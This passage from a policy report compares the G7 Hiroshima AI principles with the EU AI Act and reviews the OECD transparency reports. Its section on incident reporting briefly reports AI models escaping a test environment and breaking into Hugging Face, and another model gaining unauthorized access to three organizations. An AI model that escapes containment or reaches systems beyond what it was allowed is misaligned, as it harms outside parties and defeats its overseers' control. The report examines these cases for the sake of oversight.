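| 7. Mark AI-generated content | Machine-readable marks, deepfake labels, chatbot notices | Stricter |
| 8. Prioritize safety research | None | No equivalent |
| 9. Address global challenges | None, apart from a duty to support staff's AI literacy | No equivalent |
| 10. Develop and use standards | Following European standards brings a presumption of conformity | Similar, with a legal reward |
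| 11. Protect data and copyright | Copyright policy and public training summary | Stricter |

Principles 8 and 9 unsurprisingly have no equivalent. A regulator can check whether a company has a copyright policy, but would struggle to decide whether it had given the climate crisis enough priority.

The difference over principle 3 is more important, because the G7 Code, though voluntary, calls for public reports of red-teaming results and the Act does not. Under the Act, providers document their tests for the AI Office, which must protect trade secrets. The training summary is the only document described above that every provider must publish. The Act therefore gives officials much more information than the G7 text does, but it may give the public less.

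### What the CeSIA mapping measured

In June 2026 the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organization, compared the EU rules with the revised questionnaire that companies answer about the G7 Code. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reports that 80% of the questions concern requirements that the EU regime covers, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partly with it. It concludes that a company can reuse much of its EU paperwork for the questionnaire, and then use the public report to show its practices to a wider audience and compare them with its peers'.

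The second percentage applies only to the questions counted in the first, so about 46% of all the questions align strongly or partly with EU requirements. Roughly a third address a subject the EU covers but align less closely with its requirements, and a fifth have no EU counterpart. The "partly" category could include some fairly loose matches.

CeSIA also measured only how much of the questionnaire has a counterpart in the EU rules, not how much of the EU rules the questionnaire covers, so a short questionnaire could score 100% while leaving out most of the law. It counted the Code of Practice as part of the EU regime, so some of the matches may be with measures that are voluntary in the EU as well. The result supports the claim that companies can use the same evidence for the questionnaire and the EU rules. It does not show that a company that answers the questionnaire complies with the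 Act, or that its answers are true.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and informed the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026).

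Principle 4 would have asked OpenAI to work towards sharing with other developers, governments, researchers and civil society what it had learned about the models' dangerous capabilities and the failed safeguards. The public disclosure partly did this. But the G7 text sets no deadline, so a short statement several months later might also have been enough. The Code's request for testing in secure environments is arguably more relevant, since the failure began there.

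EU law was more demanding. If the Act applied, OpenAI had to send the AI Office relevant information about the incident and possible corrective measures without undue delay. The EU Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. By July, the duty to report had existed for almost a year, but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

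Bastians and Herbosch consider the incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies the escape from a testing environment as the difficulty. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a company could argue that it has no duties yet for an unreleased model. That reading seems hard to reconcile with Article 55, which also requires providers to address systemic risks from a model's development. The courts have not settled the question.

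The meaning of "serious" is also uncertain. In another case, the RubyGems incident, the AI Office knew what had happened and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had filed no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which includes confirmation from a Commission spokesperson, notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty applies.

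In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), published by the research organization GovAI, Zaheed Kara writes that EU rules have further gaps, as they require neither an independent investigation after an incident nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. Kara recommends that governments require both and extend reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Kara also recommends requiring developers to preserve specified data and plan how to fix the failures. Reporting rules outside the EU have gaps too. California officials said that the Hugging Face incident fell below their state's reporting threshold.

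Principle 4 was meant to encourage companies to share lessons across the industry, so the G7 identified a need that EU lawmakers left unmet. But a company whose models have just broken into another firm has legal and commercial reasons to disclose little about it.

By October the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The AI Office had first examined the companies' voluntary disclosures and judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes Euronews' reporting.

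### Bridge to binding law, or substitute for it?

Supporters of the voluntary approach see the G7 texts as a common reference for countries that will never pass identical laws. Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe a general shift from soft law towards binding rules, but G7 members have moved at different speeds. If they all start from the same eleven headings, their rules are more likely to cover the same subjects, and a company can prepare one set of evidence for several governments. The CeSIA mapping gives this argument some support.

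Voluntary texts are also quick to adopt. The G7 leaders published the principles about five months after opening the process, whereas the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026. Binding proposals can also fail. Canada's AI bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, while the G7 texts stayed in place.

Critics worry that governments can cite the principles as proof that they have acted, and that companies can use them to argue that a law is unnecessary. CAIDP's call for enforceable rules reflects this concern. The Canadian example can also support the critics, because the surviving principles gave Canadian regulators no new powers. But it is hard to show that the G7 text has delayed a law. The EU completed the AI Act after agreeing to the principles, and where other members have not legislated, domestic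 politics is at least as likely an explanation.

The events of 2026 support the critics on the most serious risks. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed information voluntarily, but the AI Office found this insufficient. Under the G7 text alone, the matter could have ended there, but the EU AI Act allowed the Commission to ask again and threaten to fine the companies if they refused or gave misleading answers.

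The voluntary G7 text is still useful alongside the EU AI Act because it covers public reporting, information sharing between developers and safety research, all of which the Act treats lightly or omits. It also applies in countries with no comparable law. Companies can use their EU compliance work to write a G7 report, but no EU rule currently obliges the AI Office to accept that report as evidence of compliance.

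## Do developers follow the principles, and how can anyone tell?

Nobody inspects developers to see whether they follow the principles. The main evidence is the developers' own reports, which the OECD publishes without checking. Organizations filed 25 reports in 2025 and another 35 in 2026, up to the end of November. The reports show which practices a company is willing to claim in public, but readers need other sources to find out whether the claims are true. The few outside studies suggest that companies keep such promises unevenly.

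### How the reporting framework works

In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor how organizations apply the Code of Conduct. According to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the OECD drafted a questionnaire with experts from business, universities, research institutes and civil society. Twenty organizations from ten countries tested it between 9 July and 6 September. They included AI developers, start-ups and AI auditing firms.

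The OECD launched the finished framework on 7 February 2025. In the first version, an organization answered 39 questions in seven themes:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and keeping information secure
- public reporting on advanced AI systems
- internal governance and the handling of incidents
- marking AI-generated content
- research on safety and on risks to society
- benefits to people and the world

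The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026) explains that these themes together cover the eleven actions in the Code. The framework therefore covers the Guiding Principles only indirectly, through the Code.

The OECD publishes every report in full under the name of the organization that submitted it. According to its reporting page, the OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the content beforehand, and each organization is solely responsible for the accuracy of its report. Filing a report does not certify that an organization complies with the Code. The G7 had asked for a monitoring mechanism, but the OECD only collects the answers, publishes them and looks for patterns, without checking whether they are accurate.

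### Who reported in 2025

Digital Policy Alert names 13 developers that had committed to take part by the launch. Twelve had filed by 23 April, about a week after the deadline, and Amazon filed at the end of October. Published totals for the first year differ because developers kept filing reports.

| Total | Reached on | Latest additions | Who uses this figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 23 April 2025 | First round | Japan's government, for the first publication |
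| 20 | 28 May 2025 | TELUS Digital | The OECD, in its September 2025 analysis |
| 24 | 18 November 2025 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA | Bogen and colleagues |
| 25 | 29 December 2025 | Infosys | The OECD, for the whole year |

The OECD's website now describes all 25 as part of the September analysis, but five of them arrived after it came out.

Bogen and colleagues list 24 of the reporters. Nine were Japanese, seven American, two Canadian and two German, and one each came from Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. Eighteen were large organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but the list also includes a South Korean preparatory school and three businesses with fewer than ten employees. No French, British or Italian organization reported that year. Organizations in 13 Friends Group countries, including Indonesia and Nigeria, were not eligible because the OECD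 accepted reports only from organizations in its member countries, GPAI members and countries that adhere to its AI recommendation.

### What the first 20 reports contained

Perset and Fialho Esposito's OECD paper *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyzes the first 20 reports. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarizes the results by theme.

Many organizations reported testing their systems with red-teaming and AI tools. Developers of highly capable models had also set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add safeguards. This goes further than the Code, which has no such thresholds. For security, organizations combined measures such as filtering training data, moderating outputs and hiring people to attack their networks. Many had put existing committees or the board in charge of AI governance and had plans for responding to incidents.

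Companies that sell to consumers published documents describing their models, while companies that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts, which outsiders usually cannot read. Organizations worked more with governments and universities than with civil society.

The weakest area was the marking of AI-generated content. Most organizations told users about AI through their policies or product design, but only some larger firms were piloting watermarks, cryptographic signatures and similar tools. This is roughly what one would expect, since principle 7 calls for provenance data only where it is technically feasible. The OECD also found that investment in safety research was growing, but one round of self-reports is weak evidence of a trend.

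### Can readers compare or verify the reports?

Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 organizations to report, seven of them Japanese companies and four American. Some companies wrote for governments or international bodies, and others for business customers, the general public or their own employees. Many interviewees found some questions unclear and did not know how much detail to give, or whether to describe a particular model or the whole company.

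In June 2025 the three researchers presented a draft scoring scheme and a sample ranking at a meeting in Tokyo. Most of the interviewees attended, along with officials and academics. Some participants objected strongly, fearing that a ranking would discourage companies from taking part and penalize honest ones. The researchers accepted much of this criticism. They cited Goodhart's law, people's tendency to work on improving a score once others judge them by it, and suggested leaving audits to separate schemes.

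The companies had an interest in arguing against a ranking, since it would expose weak practices. But the worry that a ranking would discourage honest reporting is reasonable. A company that described a failed test could rank below one that described nothing, and a company that disliked its score could stop reporting.

Bogen and colleagues point out that a company with unusually good practices gains little reputation from filing a report if readers cannot compare it with others. Their study, published in January 2026 by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, drew on the 24 reports, 110 survey responses and interviews. They recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey does not represent the AI industry as a whole. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, which states that donations did not influence the findings.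 One author has since joined Amazon Web Services.

The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Microsoft's was the longest, while OpenAI's was 30 pages, Google's 28 and Anthropic's 10. Length is a poor guide to quality, but the range suggests how little the reports had in common. Thirteen organizations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. A third of the organizations relied heavily on links, sometimes in place of an answer. That makes it hard to track a company's practices over time, because the company can change or delete the linked page.

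Verification was the more serious problem. Most organizations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were piloting. They described red-teaming programs but rarely gave error rates or test scores, so readers could not tell whether the programs worked. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer truthfully in very general terms. They also suggest that developers under the heaviest public scrutiny may give less detail than they could, preferring to point readers to existing documents.

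Even some of the organizations that helped design the framework have not filed reports. Ema and colleagues list 17 contributors, including Databricks, Meta, Mistral AI and the risk management group SaferAI. Fewer than half had filed when Bogen and colleagues counted. One more, the Canadian software company OpenText, has filed since.

Supporters of the framework reply that much of its value is to the companies themselves. Several participants told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and got their technical, legal and executive teams talking to each other. Companies can also read about their peers' practices and copy them. Business at OECD (2025), which represents industry, welcomed a common format for sharing good practices and supported keeping participation voluntary.

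The internal benefit is believable, especially for a company that had never written its AI policies down in one place. But the evidence for it comes from the participants themselves, and some interviewees had mostly rearranged information that was already public. It also doesn't answer the criticism about verification, because better coordination inside a company does little to help outsiders check whether its safeguards work. Bogen and colleagues propose a fairly modest remedy, in which companies would state which parts of a report an independent auditor had reviewed, when, and with what result.

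### The May 2026 revision

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organizations from seven countries. The new questionnaire distinguishes between organizations that develop models, those that build applications on them and those that deploy them, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role (OECD, 2026). This addresses a complaint from the first round, when TELUS Digital, for example, marked several sections as not applicable.

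Several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text, so readers can count how many organizations claim a practice and read how each one describes it. This should make comparison much easier. The OECD also simplified the form for small businesses and added questions about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching files or sending messages.

The revision does much less about verification. The OECD still doesn't check the reports, and ticking a box is even easier than writing a vague paragraph. Participants in the first round had suggested a logo to reward those who report, and the OECD now offers recognition under a Hiroshima AI Process brand. The OECD warns that the brand doesn't endorse an organization's practices or certify that it follows the Code, but a customer who sees the brand without the warning could easily assume otherwise.

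### The 2026 reports

Between June and September 2026, 31 organizations reported under the new version, 16 of which had also reported in 2025. France, which held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch, went from no reports to nine, more than any other country. Four small organizations have filed since, but no organization based in Britain or Italy has reported yet. The OECD's next full analysis will include reports that arrive by 15 January 2027.

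The most detailed results so far concern agents. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), 26 of the 31 organizations build or deploy them. Of those 26, 20 described specific ways to identify the risks agents create, and 16 explained how they cover agents when managing risk over a system's life. Only eight assessed the whole system, meaning the model together with its tools, data, memory and connections to other systems.

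The last figure is the most worrying because an agent's risk depends heavily on what it can reach. A model that might be harmless when it can only draft text could be dangerous when it can move money or change code. The OECD counted only what organizations wrote, so some of the other 18 may assess the whole system without having mentioned it. A lack of resources does not seem to be the main obstacle, since one business with fewer than ten employees checks which tools and connections each AI product can use and what it could do without a person involved.

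### Which leading developers reported

The table shows reports published by 30 November 2026.

| Developer | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Pledged, not filed |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | Pledged, not filed |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai | No | No |

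More than 50 organizations had pledged to use the new version when the OECD launched it, but only about 20 of them had reported by the end of November. Pledging did not reliably predict filing, since Mistral AI pledged but has never filed, and Anthropic reported without being on the list. Amazon's lapse is less serious, because the OECD asks for yearly updates and Amazon's first report was only 13 months old.

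The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers, notes that the three Chinese companies are outside the G7. Being outside the G7 does not by itself prevent an organization from reporting, since Indian, Israeli and South Korean organizations have done so. It also cannot explain the absence of Meta and xAI, which are both American. Meta even helped to design the questionnaire.

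### Evidence from outside the reports

No outside study has scored companies against the eleven principles. The nearest substitute is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which examined promises that 16 companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. Those promises cover many of the same topics as the principles, including red-teaming, information sharing, model weight security and marking AI-generated content. The researchers split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence that the companies had made public by the end of 2024.

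The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed for every risk area in the commitments, and the researchers found evidence of non-public information sharing with the government only for those two. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, with an average of 17% in the study's abstract and 23% in its results table. The figures differ because Palantir has full marks in the table and zero in the text. Ten other companies scored zero in both.

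A zero meant that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and several of the 16 barely develop models at all. High scores can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92% on marking content, but many earned the points automatically because they made no audio or image models.

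The study also compared some companies' own accounts of their conduct with the evidence. Meta counted its public documents about its models as information sharing, although the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bounty program for security flaws but didn't specify that it covered AI systems. These accounts weren't necessarily false, but both companies interpreted loosely worded promises in ways that suited them. A company answering the OECD's questionnaire can do the same.

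The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent and covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. The OECD had published reports from three of the companies in it, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These three received the highest overall grades, though the best was only a C+. Their ranking is weak evidence that reporting goes along with better practice, because reporting was itself one of the index's 37 indicators.

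The index also includes evidence on principle 4, about sharing information. OpenAI regularly publishes accounts of how it has stopped malicious uses of its products, but it told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. That answer seems inconsistent with its signature of the EU Code of Practice, which requires such reports. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members agreed in 2025 to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that members had done so, but it did not disclose which companies had shared information or about what kinds of incidents.
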